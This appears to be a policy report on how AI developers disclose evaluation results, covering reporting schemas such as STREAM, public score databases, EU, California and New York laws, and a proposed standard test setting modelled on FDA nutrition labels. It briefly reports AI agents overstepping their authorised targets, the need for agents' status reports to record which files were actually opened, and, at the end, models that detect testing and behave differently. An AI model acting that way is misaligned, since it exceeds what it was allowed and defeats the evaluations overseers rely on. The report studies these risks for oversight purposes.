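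For tests of bad behaviour, the cautious choice is to report the worst result across the settings. OpenAI's note that scores are the maximum at any effort is ambiguous, because a lower score is better on most of its alignment tests. Taken literally, the note means OpenAI printed the worst rate, but a reader could equally take "maximum" to mean the best performance. The number of trials also matters. OpenAI reports that Astra went beyond its authorised target in 0% of cases on one test, but the announcement doesn't give the number of cases. If there were 100, the true rate could still be as high as 3%, and an agent that oversteps in 3% of tasks would have about a 78% chance of doing so at least once in 50 tasks.

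## What do reporting schemas for evaluations and model cards ask for, and do developers fill them in?

Several groups have designed schemas that ask developers to disclose their testing choices, such as how many questions a model faced, how many times it tried and what settings it used. All of these schemas are voluntary, and they mostly leave the choices to the developer, as the FDA's 1973 nutrition format left the serving size to the company. Developers leave out much of what the schemas ask for, although the largest audit of their reporting probably overstates the omissions.

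### From model card to system card

In 2019 Margaret Mitchell and eight colleagues proposed that developers publish a short "model card" with each machine-learning model. The card would describe the model's intended uses, the data used to test it, and its results for different groups of people. Separate results make it harder to hide a weakness behind an average. Suppose a face-recognition system is right for 95% of 900 people with lighter skin and 65% of 100 people with darker skin. A developer who reported only the overall accuracy, 92%, would be telling the truth but leaving out that the system is wrong for more than a third of the people with darker skin.

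The idea spread widely, but the cards grew into long reports with no common format. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) observe in *STREAM (ChemBio)* that developers often write up their safety tests like scientific papers but omit basic details of the method. Several in-house teams and outside testers may contribute to one report, often under severe time pressure before a launch. Companies also report different details, so a figure that appears in one company's report may be missing from another's.

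### STREAM's 28 criteria

STREAM is the most detailed of the schemas and the narrowest in scope, covering benchmark tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. McCaslin and colleagues consulted 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies, and wrote a three-page template for developers to fill in.

| Part of STREAM | Criteria | What the developer should report |
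| --- | --- | --- |
| Threat relevance | 3 | The ability tested; which scores would cause or remove concern; an example question and answer |
| Test construction and grading | 9 | Number of questions; answer format; who wrote the answer key; who or what did the grading, and how reliably |
| Elicitation (how testers got the model to do its best) | 3 | Model version; active safeguards; prompts, tools and computing limits |
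| Performance | 3 | Typical or best scores; margin of error and number of runs; results under other conditions |
| Baseline | 5 | Human experts' scores, qualifications and working conditions, or a reason for having none and another comparison |
| Interpretation | 5 | Conclusion about risk; what would have changed it; likely improvements; time for review; disagreements |

Some criteria are alternatives, so no test has to meet all 28. A report gets one point for each criterion it fully satisfies and half a point for each where it meets only a stated minimum.

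STREAM's rule on the number of questions covers the choice of denominator. To get full credit, a developer that uses 150 questions from a 200-question test must report both numbers and explain how it chose the 150. If it reports only the 150, it gets half a point. Developers should also disclose refusals that affected the result, for example by stating how many questions the model refused.

STREAM requires developers to report results for major variations in testing conditions or admit that they tested none. McCaslin and colleagues illustrate this rule with an invented model that scores 47.3% under standard conditions, 52.6% with extra supporting software, and 63.7% with that software, more computing and the best of five attempts counted. In another of their examples, a score below 60% is strong evidence that a model lacks a dangerous ability. By that standard, only the first two results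 would be reassuring.

The developer should also say whether it set a threshold like the 60% before or after running the test. Otherwise it could see a score of 63.7% and then decide that only scores above 65% were worrying.

STREAM still lets developers choose whether to report the average score, the best score or some other statistic, though they need to justify the choice for full credit. They can also get full marks for a badly designed test, because STREAM assesses only the reporting. McCaslin and colleagues warn against using it to judge whether a model is safe.

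One of STREAM's stricter rules is that the information must be in the model report itself. If human experts' scores appear only in the paper that introduced a benchmark, the developer gets no credit for them. This saves readers from piecing together a result from several documents.

### Three model reports from 2025

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compares the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro with STREAM. All three reports predate STREAM, so the companies could not have followed it. Reed and colleagues also helped write STREAM, and they chose reports that were among the most detailed of the time.

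| Report and test | Criteria at least partly met |
| --- | --- |
| o3, laboratory protocols | 11 of 20 |
| o3, long-form questions on biological risk | 8 of 22 |
| Claude 4, best-reported test | 11 of 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, best-reported tests | 5 of 19 |
| Best entry for each criterion, from any report | 16 of 23 |

The last row is the most favorable because it combines the best parts of every report. It shows what developers could already disclose, but no single report was that good. Only eight of those 16 criteria were fully met by any report.

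No report met the other seven criteria at all. None gave an example question, a full account of elicitation, or a clear statement of what evidence would have changed its conclusions. Anthropic, for instance, described a private set of 33 questions as testing knowledge of biological weapons, so readers could not tell whether the model had to recall facts or plan a series of steps, which are very different abilities.

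The companies could have filled some gaps by copying each other. All three used a version of the same virology test. Google gave a margin of error but no scores for human experts, while OpenAI and Anthropic did the reverse.

Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that it had improved but not how good it was. When Reed and colleagues added experts' scores, the model beat the experts on three of six tests and roughly matched them on the other three. The comparison is imperfect because the experts had taken a harder version of the virology test. Even so, readers would judge the risk very differently if they were told that the model was about as good as an expert, rather than only that it was better than the last one.

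The format of a test's questions can hide a difference between models, as it did in OpenAI's o3 report. OpenAI used a version of the virology test with one correct option per question, and both o3 and the older o1 scored 59%. SecureBio, which created the test, later ran both models on a harder version in which they had to find every correct option, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. The report was accurate, and OpenAI had stated which format it used, but the result gave the impression that o3 was no better at virology than o1. OpenAI could hardly have warned readers that its format differed from the one SecureBio recommends, because SecureBio published that recommendation only after the o3 report.

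Judging whether a report meets a criterion is partly subjective. Two people assessed most of the tests independently before all three assessors discussed them, and they invited the companies to object. Three reports from one spring are a small sample. Reed and colleagues also had the impression that reporting was becoming more detailed.

### When disclosure could be dangerous

A full report on a test of a model's weapons capabilities could help people who want to cause harm. An example question might name a promising way to modify a virus, and a description of elicitation might explain how to bypass the model's safeguards. Developers may also want to protect commercial secrets, or to keep test questions out of the training data of future models, which could otherwise score well by memorising the answers.

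STREAM allows developers to redact sensitive details. In one invented example, McCaslin and colleagues remove the pathogen's name, the genes involved and the laboratory steps, but readers can still see that the question asks for a detailed protocol and is harder than about half of the questions in the test. If even a redacted version would reveal too much, the developer can keep the details out of the report without losing credit, provided it gives them to an independent third party, such as a government AI security institute, and prints that party's statement in the report.

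This is a reasonable compromise, but readers have to trust a reviewer instead of checking the evidence themselves. The statement can also be selective. After the same review, a reviewer could truthfully write "We received a full description of the elicitation" or "We checked the elicitation and found it adequate", but readers learn much only from the second. A fixed format for these statements would help, with lines for what the reviewer saw, how long they had and what they could not check.

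Also, only a few fields are dangerous to publish. An attacker learns nothing useful from the number of questions, the number of attempts or the margin of error, so danger is a poor reason to leave them out.

### A record that software can read

Even carefully written reports are hard to compare by the hundreds if their figures appear only in the text. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) describes a shared format for storing test results as structured data, and software that converts results from common harnesses and leaderboards into that format. By May 2026 the project's public collection held over 200,000 results.

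Each record must identify the source of the result, the model, the software that ran the test, the data and the score. It must also include an explanation of how to read the score, since a high number is good on a coding test but bad on a test of how often a model is abusive. The source section has a field for whether the model's developer or someone else ran the test. The margin of error, the model's settings and its individual answers are optional.

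Batzner and colleagues made much of the format optional because a stricter one would have excluded most existing results. Records omit unknown settings rather than filling in defaults, which makes the gaps easy to count.

The format can also reveal a hidden change of denominator. Researchers often measure language models by their perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text better. The formula is

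perplexity = *e*^(*L* ÷ *N*),

where *L* is the model's total prediction error and *N* is the length of the text. Some software measures length in words. Other software uses tokens, the pieces into which a model splits text. The table shows results for two models on the same text, and each model's total error is the same in both columns.

| Model | Perplexity per token | Perplexity per word |
| --- | --- | --- |
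| OPT-6.7B | 10.86 | 12.29 |
| Llama-2-7B | 5.47 | 8.79 |

Llama's perplexity is 50% lower than OPT's when measured per token, but only 28% lower when measured per word. Llama splits the text into more tokens, so its error per token looks smaller. A paper could report either measure as "perplexity", and a reader who compared one model's per-token figure with the other's per-word figure would get a meaningless result.

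Different harnesses can cause even larger gaps. The older model LLaMA 65B has published scores of 63.7 and 48.8 on the same general-knowledge benchmark. Every Eval Ever records both scores, with details of where each came from, without marking either as correct.

How often people fill in the optional fields depends on how one counts. Only about 2% of the results in the collection include the platform that ran the model, but the average is 27% if each of the 31 reporting formats counts equally, however many results it contributed. The same generous method gives 23% for the temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's answers are, and 30% for the number of questions, which is part of the information on uncertainty.

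### Tracing a score to its source

*EVALUATION CARDS*, by Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), builds on these records. Its software combines them with descriptions of benchmarks and models, then shows readers what is known about each score and what is missing. Developers do not have to fill in anything, which matters because earlier forms and checklists have rarely been adopted.

The software first traces every score through up to five levels. For example, a leaderboard might list GPT-5's score on "MATH", a family of mathematics tests, as 99.4%. The card shows that this score measures accuracy on the advanced mathematics section of a benchmark called MATH-500, in a collection run by Artificial Analysis. Readers who check the card can therefore tell when a developer presents a good result on one section as a result for the whole family.

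The software then runs four checks:

- **Can someone repeat the test?** It flags a result if the temperature or the maximum length of the model's output is missing. For tests of agents, it also looks for the harness, the plan of the evaluation and limits such as the number of turns.
- **How complete is the documentation?** It calculates the share of 28 fields that have been filled in for each benchmark.
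- **Who reported the score?** It separates developers' results from outsiders' and shows whether more than one party has reported.
- **Do the scores agree?** It flags scores that differ by more than 5% of the metric's scale.

On a scale of 0 to 100, the last check would flag scores of 80 and 86 but not 80 and 84. It doesn't account for the number of questions, so it would flag a six-point gap on a 50-question test, which could easily be luck, and miss a four-point gap on a 10,000-question test, which would almost certainly be real.

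Readers can see the results as technical fields or in plain language, such as "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." The cards give no grades because Reuel and colleagues worry that developers would present a high completeness score as proof of a good test, when it would show only that the test was thoroughly documented.

Other groups are working on similar formats. EvalCards, a separate 2025 proposal despite its name, documents individual evaluations. In January 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, the US standards institute, published an initial draft of guidance on benchmark evaluations.

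### What the June 2026 audit found

Reuel and colleagues applied their checks to 101,955 public results for 5,816 models. The percentages have several different denominators, which are easy to confuse.

| Finding | Share | Counted out of |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At least one setting needed to repeat the test is missing | 96.5% | 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric |
| Basic settings filled in, developers' results | 0.0% | 180 model and benchmark pairs reported by both sides |
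| Basic settings filled in, outsiders' results | 16.6% | The same 180 pairs |
| Only one party has reported a score | 98.2% | 49,865 model and benchmark pairs |
| Scores differ by more than the threshold | 51.9% | 181 groups of scores from several organisations |

The first result is striking because, for most tests, a record needs only the temperature and the maximum output length to pass. Repeating the test also requires other details, such as the exact prompts. Every record for agents lacked the evaluation plan and the limits, even though the harness can change an agent's score enormously.

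Because 98.2% of pairs have a single source, readers usually have no second score to compare with the first. In 181 groups, several organisations' scores could be compared on the same metric, and in 94 of these (51.9%) the scores differed by more than the threshold. Reuel and colleagues also report such a difference in only 7.2% of the roughly 900 pairs with several reporting parties. Many of those pairs probably had no two scores on the same metric, so they could not have been flagged. If so, 51.9% is the better estimate of how often comparable scores disagree, though it comes from a small and unusual part of the data.

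Developers were more often the only source for tests of agents (15.1%) than for safety tests (0.8%). Reporting by the developer alone is therefore most common in an area where results depend heavily on the harness.

### What the scraped data cannot show

A field in the database may be empty even if the developer published the information. Many records come from leaderboards and papers, and software that copies a table of scores may miss footnotes about the settings, such as those in OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra.

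This could explain part of the gap between developers and outsiders. Outsiders' results may come more often from standard harnesses, whose logs include the temperature and output limit in a form that converts automatically. A developer that printed the same settings in a 200-page system card could still have a blank record. Reed and colleagues found that many model reports give some basic information about elicitation, so the true rate is probably above zero. Still, the audit shows that people who rely on public score databases can almost never repeat a developer's test.

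The median benchmark scored 10.7% for completeness, which is equivalent to three of the 28 fields. This low score mostly reflects gaps in the database, which had a detailed description for only 211 of the 635 benchmarks. Among the benchmarks used to test GPT-5, those with a description scored 93% and the rest scored 11%. The creators of the benchmarks without a description may have documented them well elsewhere.

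Some of the disagreements between scores may be false alarms. In a check of 200 benchmark names, the software identified only 77.4% correctly, so it may sometimes treat two different tests as one. In one reported disagreement, Llama 3.2 scored 20.9% on a benchmark according to Hugging Face and 61.8% according to Arcadia Impact, but the two organisations may have tested different sizes of the model.

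Checking a random sample of the blank fields against the original reports could resolve much of this uncertainty by showing which missing settings developers never published and which the database failed to collect.

### Are companies becoming less open?

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies out of 100 on what they disclose about their main models, including training data, testing and use. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14.

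Part of the fall may come from changes to the index. Wan and colleagues revised the 100 indicators and added companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. In 2024 the companies submitted their own reports, but in 2025 the researchers had to gather the information themselves for six of the 13 companies, and may have missed things that a cooperative company would have pointed out.

Changes in the list of companies cannot fully explain the fall in scores, however. Amazon, Anthropic and Google each lost between two and six points, OpenAI lost 14, Meta 29 and Mistral 37. Some companies also stopped disclosing certain information. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs published the computing power and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it did not.

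The fall is weak evidence that test reporting got worse, because the index also covers many other topics. Companies were most secretive about training data, computing power and the effects of their models after release. They tended to publish test results, but with too little detail for outsiders to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the test questions, so readers can't tell whether a model scored well because of its ability or because it had memorized answers.

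### Which choices the schemas leave open

Each schema exposes some of the ways a developer can flatter a model.

| Developer's choice | STREAM | Every Eval Ever | Evaluation Cards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leaving out questions | Both totals and the method of selection, for full credit | Number of questions optional | Shows which section of a benchmark the score covers |
| Counting the best of several attempts | Sampling method and number of runs | Settings optional | Records the number of attempts if the metric's name includes it |
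| Choosing the harness and budget | Tools and computing limits | Harness required, limits optional | Flags missing details for agents |
| Hiding the margin of error | Required | Optional | Ignores it when comparing scores |
| Choosing a weak comparison | Human experts or a justified alternative | No comparison required | Shows other organisations' scores for the same model |
| Publishing only the good results | Not covered | Not covered | Has a field for a link to a plan published in advance |

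The schemas require disclosure but put few limits on how developers run their tests. Every Eval Ever's software rejects a record that lacks a required field, and a report earns no credit under STREAM for information that appears only in another document. A developer can still give its model 100 attempts or drop the hardest questions, as long as it says so. The FDA went further in 1993 by setting the amount of food a claim had to cover. The closest equivalent in AI testing is a common test condition, such as ARC Prize's standard harness.

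Disclosing test settings is more flexible than fixing them by rule, which helps when models and tests change every few months. A schema that allowed only one attempt, for example, would understate the danger from a persistent hacker. But readers then have to notice the settings and work out what difference they make, which is harder than allowing for the weight of a slice of bread.

Publishing only the good results is the hardest choice to expose, because a schema covers only results that the developer has already decided to report. A developer could address this by publishing a list of its planned tests before running them, so that readers could later check for missing results. Evaluation Cards has a field for a link to such a plan, but it was empty for every benchmark in the June 2026 audit. STREAM asks whether the developer registered its criteria for judging risk in advance, but does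 not require a list of every test it ran. A developer that publishes only the benchmarks on which it beat its rival could therefore fill in every field of all three schemas truthfully.

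## Who would set, check and update a mandatory format for AI reports?

A law could take away the choices that voluntary schemas leave to developers, but someone would have to write and update the format and check the entries. For food labels, an outside body, the FDA, sets the reference amount of food on which each claim is based and defines claim words such as "low". Laboratories can test the product, false labels carry penalties, and the FDA can revise the reference amounts. AI laws in Europe, California and New York have penalties, but none has an equivalent of the reference amount.

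### How the FDA checks a label

A food company works out its own nutrition figures, and the FDA does not tell it how. To check the figures, the FDA follows a procedure in eCFR's *Title 21*. It takes 12 packages from one lot, such as a day's production, each from a different randomly chosen shipping case. A laboratory mixes the contents and tests the mixture.

| Nutrient | Limit for the mixture | Example |
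| --- | --- | --- |
| Calories, fat, cholesterol, sodium, sugars | At most 120% of the declared amount | Label shows 140 mg of sodium: up to 168 mg passes |
| Protein, fibre, vitamins and minerals naturally in the food | At least 80% of the declared amount | Label shows 10 g of protein: 8 g passes |
| The same nutrients when the company adds them | At least 100% of the declared amount | Label shows 10 mg of iron: 9 mg fails |

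The FDA also allows for the normal error of the laboratory method before it takes action. The limits apply only to errors that make the food look healthier than it is. A company that declares 140 mg of sodium when the soup contains 120 mg is within the rules, because its customers get less sodium than they expected.

A 20% margin is generous. A soup labelled 140 mg that contains 165 mg passes, although it is saltier than a rival correctly labelled 150 mg. But ingredients vary from batch to batch, so a much tighter limit would punish companies that measured honestly.

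The laboratory test depends on the fixed denominator, the weight in grams that the label gives beside the serving size. Nobody could check a sodium figure for "1 slice" without knowing what the slice weighs. Some figures, such as added sugars, rest on records instead of a laboratory test. A company that cannot produce those records has misbranded its food even if the figure is right.

Selling misbranded food is illegal, and the government can ask a court to seize it or stop its sale. The FDA's label inspection programme includes laboratory samples and checks on ingredient lists and allergen warnings.

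### Europe's form has no line for test scores

The European Union's AI Act has placed duties on developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. The European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, according to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Developers can show compliance by following a Code of Practice or in some other way. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that those who sign the Code get less paperwork and more legal certainty.

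The Code comes with the European Commission's *Model Documentation Form*, which looks a little like a nutrition panel. It lists fields such as the model's size, training data, training compute and energy use, and recommends lengths for written answers, from 20 words on the model's architecture to 400 on its training. The form also has sensible rules for precision. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, gets the number of parameters to two significant figures, while companies that build on the model get a range, such as 100 to 500 billion. Developers that report the size of their training data must define the unit, such as tokens, images or hours of video.

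The form has no field for evaluation scores. It has one for the computing power needed to run the model, but the developer chooses the task used to measure it. Suppose one developer reports 4 × 10¹⁶ operations to generate 20,000 tokens and another reports 10¹⁷ to generate 100,000. The first model seems to need less than half as much computing, but it needs twice as much per token. The soda makers had the same freedom when they counted half a can as a serving. The Commission could remove this freedom for AI developers by adopting a "delegated act", a kind of secondary law, that sets a measurement method. The form lets developers choose their own method only until then.

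Few people see the completed form. The AI Office and, through it, national authorities get information from the form on request. Companies that build on the model receive their part without having to ask. The *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025), held in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, only encourages developers to consider publishing the form. Signatories don't have to use the form if they have documented everything it covers.

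### The Model Report

Developers of the most capable models also owe the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report. The Act classes these models as carrying "systemic risk", meaning they could cause large-scale harm. The Code's safety chapter is stricter about test results than any of the voluntary schemas. The report must include all results relevant to understanding the systemic risks, and explain how the developer ran and scored each test, how it elicited the model's best performance, and how the scores compare across settings and with human baselines.

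The duty to report "all results" forbids a developer from keeping the good results and dropping the bad ones, which the voluntary schemas allow. But the developer still decides which results are relevant, and the duty mostly doesn't cover the coding and maths scores in a launch announcement.

The developer must also supply at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the AI Office can ask for more. If the grading software wrongly marked 10% of the answers as correct, five samples would include at least one of those answers only 41% of the time (1 − 0.9⁵), while fifty samples would include one more than 99% of the time. But the developer draws the samples, whereas the FDA's rules require the 12 packages to come from randomly chosen cases.

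The Code sets a standard of effort for testing conditions but gives no numbers. Developers must use state-of-the-art methods to bring out a model's abilities. These methods must at least match what people trying to misuse the model could manage, and must also match how customers will use it. One developer could meet this standard with five attempts and another with 50. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares eight developers' methods against this part of the Code. It records very different settings, including flexible token limits in hacking tests and scores over five attempts in weapons tests.

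The phrase "similarly safe or safer" is the Code's closest equivalent to a nutrient content claim like "low sodium", and it also depends on a numerical test. A developer can apply it to a model, and so avoid some duties, if the model scores no higher than an accepted reference model on benchmarks of general and dangerous abilities and meets two other conditions. However, the developer picks the benchmarks and benefits from low scores, so it has a reason to test the model half-heartedly. The Code requires rigorous tests and a safety margin to prevent this.

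The AI Office receives the Model Report with only the redactions that national security law requires. Outside evaluators must normally test the model too, unless it is "similarly safe or safer" or the developer has looked for qualified evaluators and found none. The public gets only a summary, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce the risks. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information and access to models. The Code is voluntary, but developers that break the Act can be fined up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

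### California and New York

California's legislature found that the public needs "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting", but the law it passed sets no standard format. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) gives the full text of the law, which has been in force since January 2026. The law covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, so it excludes a capable model trained with less computation, even if that model's test results are worrying.

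Every developer of such a model must publish a transparency report on release, with details such as the release date, languages and intended uses. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how far outsiders took part. Catastrophic risk means a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The developer can include these summaries in an ordinary system card. The law does not require developers to report the number of attempts, the budget or the number of questions.

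One provision does address selective framing by barring developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk, and a true statement can mislead. The ban doesn't apply to statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances, or cover the ordinary benchmark scores that developers advertise most. Only the Attorney General can sue, and only large developers face fines, which are capped at $1 million per violation. According to the California State Assembly, amendments had cut that maximum from $10 million.

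New York's RAISE Act copies most of this. The version in New York State Senate's *S. 8828* takes effect on 1 January 2027, so as of December 2026 no developer has to comply with it. Fines go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The original bill required an outside review of the safety plan, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*, but the final law requires a large developer only to describe how it uses third parties.

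New York does prescribe one form, a disclosure statement that large developers must file every two years in a format that a new state office chooses. The statement covers their names, addresses, owners and contact people, but not how their models performed.

| | EU Model Documentation Form | EU Model Report | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Test results | None | All those relevant to systemic risk | Summary of results on catastrophic risk | Same as California |
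| Format | Fixed fields, though the form is optional | List of required topics | Not fixed | Not fixed |
| Attempts, budget and tasks | No scores to report | Developer chooses | Developer chooses | Developer chooses |
| Who sees it | Authorities on request; companies that build on the model | AI Office; public summary if necessary | Public | Public |
| Who checks it | AI Office | AI Office and outside evaluators | Attorney General can sue; no power to test models | New state office and Attorney General; no power to test models |
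| Maximum fine | 3% of turnover or €15 million | 3% of turnover or €15 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |
| December 2026 | In force | In force | In force | Starts 1 January 2027 |

Of the five parts of the food system, only penalties exist in all three places: the EU, California and New York. Only the EU lets a public authority test the product. No law defines the words used in announcements, such as "most intelligent" or "outperforms". All three places have some way of keeping up with the technology, but there is no reference amount to revise. The EU requires developers to update the reports on their best models at least every six months if the models have changed. California will review each year which developers its law covers, and New York's office will recommend changes to its law each year from 2028.

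None of the three covers an agent's status report to its user. An outside body could not set a number for these reports, because the total changes with every task, but it could define fields such as "files assigned" and "files opened" and require the harness to fill them in. For now, a company that buys agents could demand this in its contract.

### A reference amount for AI

A reference amount for an AI test would need to specify the number of attempts, the computing budget and the set of tasks. The developer would have to report the score under those conditions, and could add a second column for the setting it prefers, much as a large food package shows figures for both a serving and the whole package. The table shows results for an invented model on a coding test with 200 tasks.

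| | Standard setting | Developer's setting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attempts per task | 1 | Best of 5 |
| Budget per task | $2 | $40 |
| Tasks counted | 200 of 200 | 180 of 200 |
| Tasks solved | 104 | 146 |
| Score | 52% | 81% |
| Most the test could cost | $400 | $7,200 |

The developer's column is correct, and a customer with $40 to spend on each task would want to see it. Readers who see both columns can also tell where the extra 29 points come from. If the 20 missing tasks count as failures, the second score falls to 73%, so eight points come from leaving tasks out and the other 21 from more attempts and more money.

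The standard column would also let a regulator define the words used in claims. For example, a developer could be allowed to write "outperforms" only if both models ran in the standard setting and the lead was larger than the margin of error. That rule would have stopped OpenAI from comparing Astra in its own harness with Sol in the standard one.

The FDA bases serving sizes on what people customarily eat. The number of attempts allowed in an AI test could likewise be based on how often customers usually retry a task and what they spend, using totals from developers' own logs. One attempt is probably about right for a question to a chatbot. A long coding job would need a bigger budget, so there would have to be categories of task, and developers would argue over which category they belonged in, as Nutella's maker did.

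Tests of dangerous abilities should allow more attempts than customary use would suggest, because an attacker will try many more times than a customer. The Code of Practice already directs developers to match both the methods of likely misusers and the model's expected use. These could become two standard settings, with perhaps one attempt for ordinary abilities and 50 for dangerous ones.

**Budget.** The choice between tokens and dollars matters as much as the choice of unit did for food. Suppose model A costs $10 per million tokens and model B costs $2.50. A limit of $2 per task allows A 200,000 tokens and B 800,000. A limit of 200,000 tokens ignores B's lower price, since B then costs only 50 cents per task. Tokens also differ in size between models. A dollar limit is more useful to buyers, but developers set their own prices and could lower them for launch week. The standard would have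 to use the price ordinary customers pay and require the token count as well.

Every task in the set should count, with timeouts and refusals recorded as failures and listed separately. Some tasks should stay private because developers could train on a published set. The FDA gets a similar effect by picking shipping cases at random, since a company can't specially prepare the boxes if it doesn't know which ones the inspector will open.

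### How an inspector could check a score

A regulator could enforce the standard column, because an outsider with access to the model could repeat the test. Its inspectors would need the exact version the developer tested, just as the FDA tests a single lot. To test for dangerous abilities, they would also need a version without the usual safeguards.

Suppose the inspector repeats the test in the table and gets 46% instead of 52%. With 200 tasks and one run each, a drop of up to about eight points could easily be luck. If the developer and the inspector had each run the test five times, a drop of more than about four points would be suspicious. A mandatory format would therefore have to fix the number of runs too.

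Copying the 20% margin from food would work badly. A developer that declared a score of 90% would comply even if the true score were 72%. If it declared a 2% rate of harmful behaviour, the true rate could be 2.4%, and an inspector would need about 8,000 trials for a good chance of detecting the difference. Calculating the margin from the number of trials would make more sense. Like the FDA's limits, it should restrict only errors that make the system look better, such as understating its rate of harmful behaviour.

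### Who would choose the setting?

The Commission has the strongest powers, but the form mentions a delegated act only for measuring computing and energy, so the Commission might need a new legal basis to set the conditions of a test. New York's office can consider "additional reporting or publication requirements", which may be enough for it to require a standard column, although nobody has tried this.

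The best technical starting point is probably the draft guidance in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which covers choosing tests, running them and reporting the results. NIST took comments on it until 31 March 2026. The guidance is voluntary, but SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they incorporate national standards into their safety frameworks, and fines them if they break their own frameworks. A developer that wrote a setting from the NIST guidance into its framework would be bound by it, without California having to pass another law.

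Whoever chose the setting would depend heavily on the companies it applied to. NIST says its draft reflects experience with leading American AI organisations, which know the most about testing but also have an interest in rules that favour their own models. A company whose model improves with long reasoning would ask for a large budget, and one with a cheap model would prefer a limit in dollars. New York will charge large developers for the cost of running its office, which funds the office but makes it financially dependent on them. An AI regulator could limit companies' influence as the FDA does, by answering comments in public and demanding data from any company that wants a change.

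### When would it change?

The FDA went 23 years between revisions of its serving sizes, and most AI benchmarks would become useless in far less time. But the FDA's trigger for a revision, a 25% change in the typical portion, would be too sensitive for AI. If customers' spending per task doubled every six months, it would rise 25% in about two months, and the standard would change before developers had finished testing under the old one.

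A review every six months would fit the timetable the EU already uses for Model Reports. The body could also replace a task set early if the tasks leaked or the best models solved nearly all of them. Each change would break the comparison with older models. To limit this, developers could report new models' scores under both the old and new settings for one cycle. Readers would then know whether a score had risen because the model improved or because the budget increased.

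### The case for a looser format

Lawmakers have so far preferred flexibility. The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) left out numerical performance indicators, told readers not to expect any in the final version, and tightened the reporting commitments instead. California's bill became law after legislators lowered the fine and simplified the disclosures. A strict format can fail to pass, or be out of date by the time it takes effect. Developers also find new kinds of risk faster than regulators can write fields for them, and a list of topics leaves room to report those risks.

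Vague duties have drawn complaints too. When New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original RAISE Act, she objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). New York responded by aligning the act with California's law. This spared developers a second set of rules but still did not specify what a summary of test results should contain.

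A fixed format is also much easier to enforce. Suppose a developer leaves 20 hard tasks out of a 200-task test for dangerous abilities. Under SB 53, the Attorney General would have to show that the summary was materially misleading, and the developer could reply that it had acted reasonably and in good faith. If the law required a score on all 200 tasks, reporting a score on 180 would plainly be a violation. A law could combine the two approaches, with a strict rule for a few numbers that outsiders can check and a looser one for everything else. That seems better than either alone, since most of a 200-page system card could not fit in a table.

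Small developers would need some relief. A single run of one benchmark can cost $20,000, so 20 benchmarks in two settings could cost $800,000. That is 0.16% of revenue for a company that takes in $500 million and perhaps a year's budget for a start-up. Europe lets smaller companies give less detail in their Model Reports, and California exempts them from the summaries. Food law takes a better approach, in which a shop with no more than $50,000 a year in food sales does not need nutrition labels unless it makes a nutrition claim. Similarly, a small developer might not have to report a standard score until it advertised that its model beat a competitor's. A cheap standard test might even help small developers by letting them show how good their models are without paying for an elaborate evaluation.

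The hardest problem is that developers would optimize for whatever the standard column measured. If it allowed one attempt and $2, they would train models to do well within those limits, perhaps at the expense of long jobs or of admitting uncertainty. Food companies responded to labels in a similar way, and their customers benefited from the removal of trans fat. Whether AI users would benefit too depends on how closely the tasks resemble real work. Keeping the tasks private and changing them regularly would help, and so would the second column.

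They would not solve the problem that a model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently. Food inspectors don't face this problem, because soup contains the same amount of salt in a laboratory as in a kitchen. Under the EU's Code, developers are to minimise this risk in their evaluations. A public harness used for every model would probably be the easiest test to recognise.
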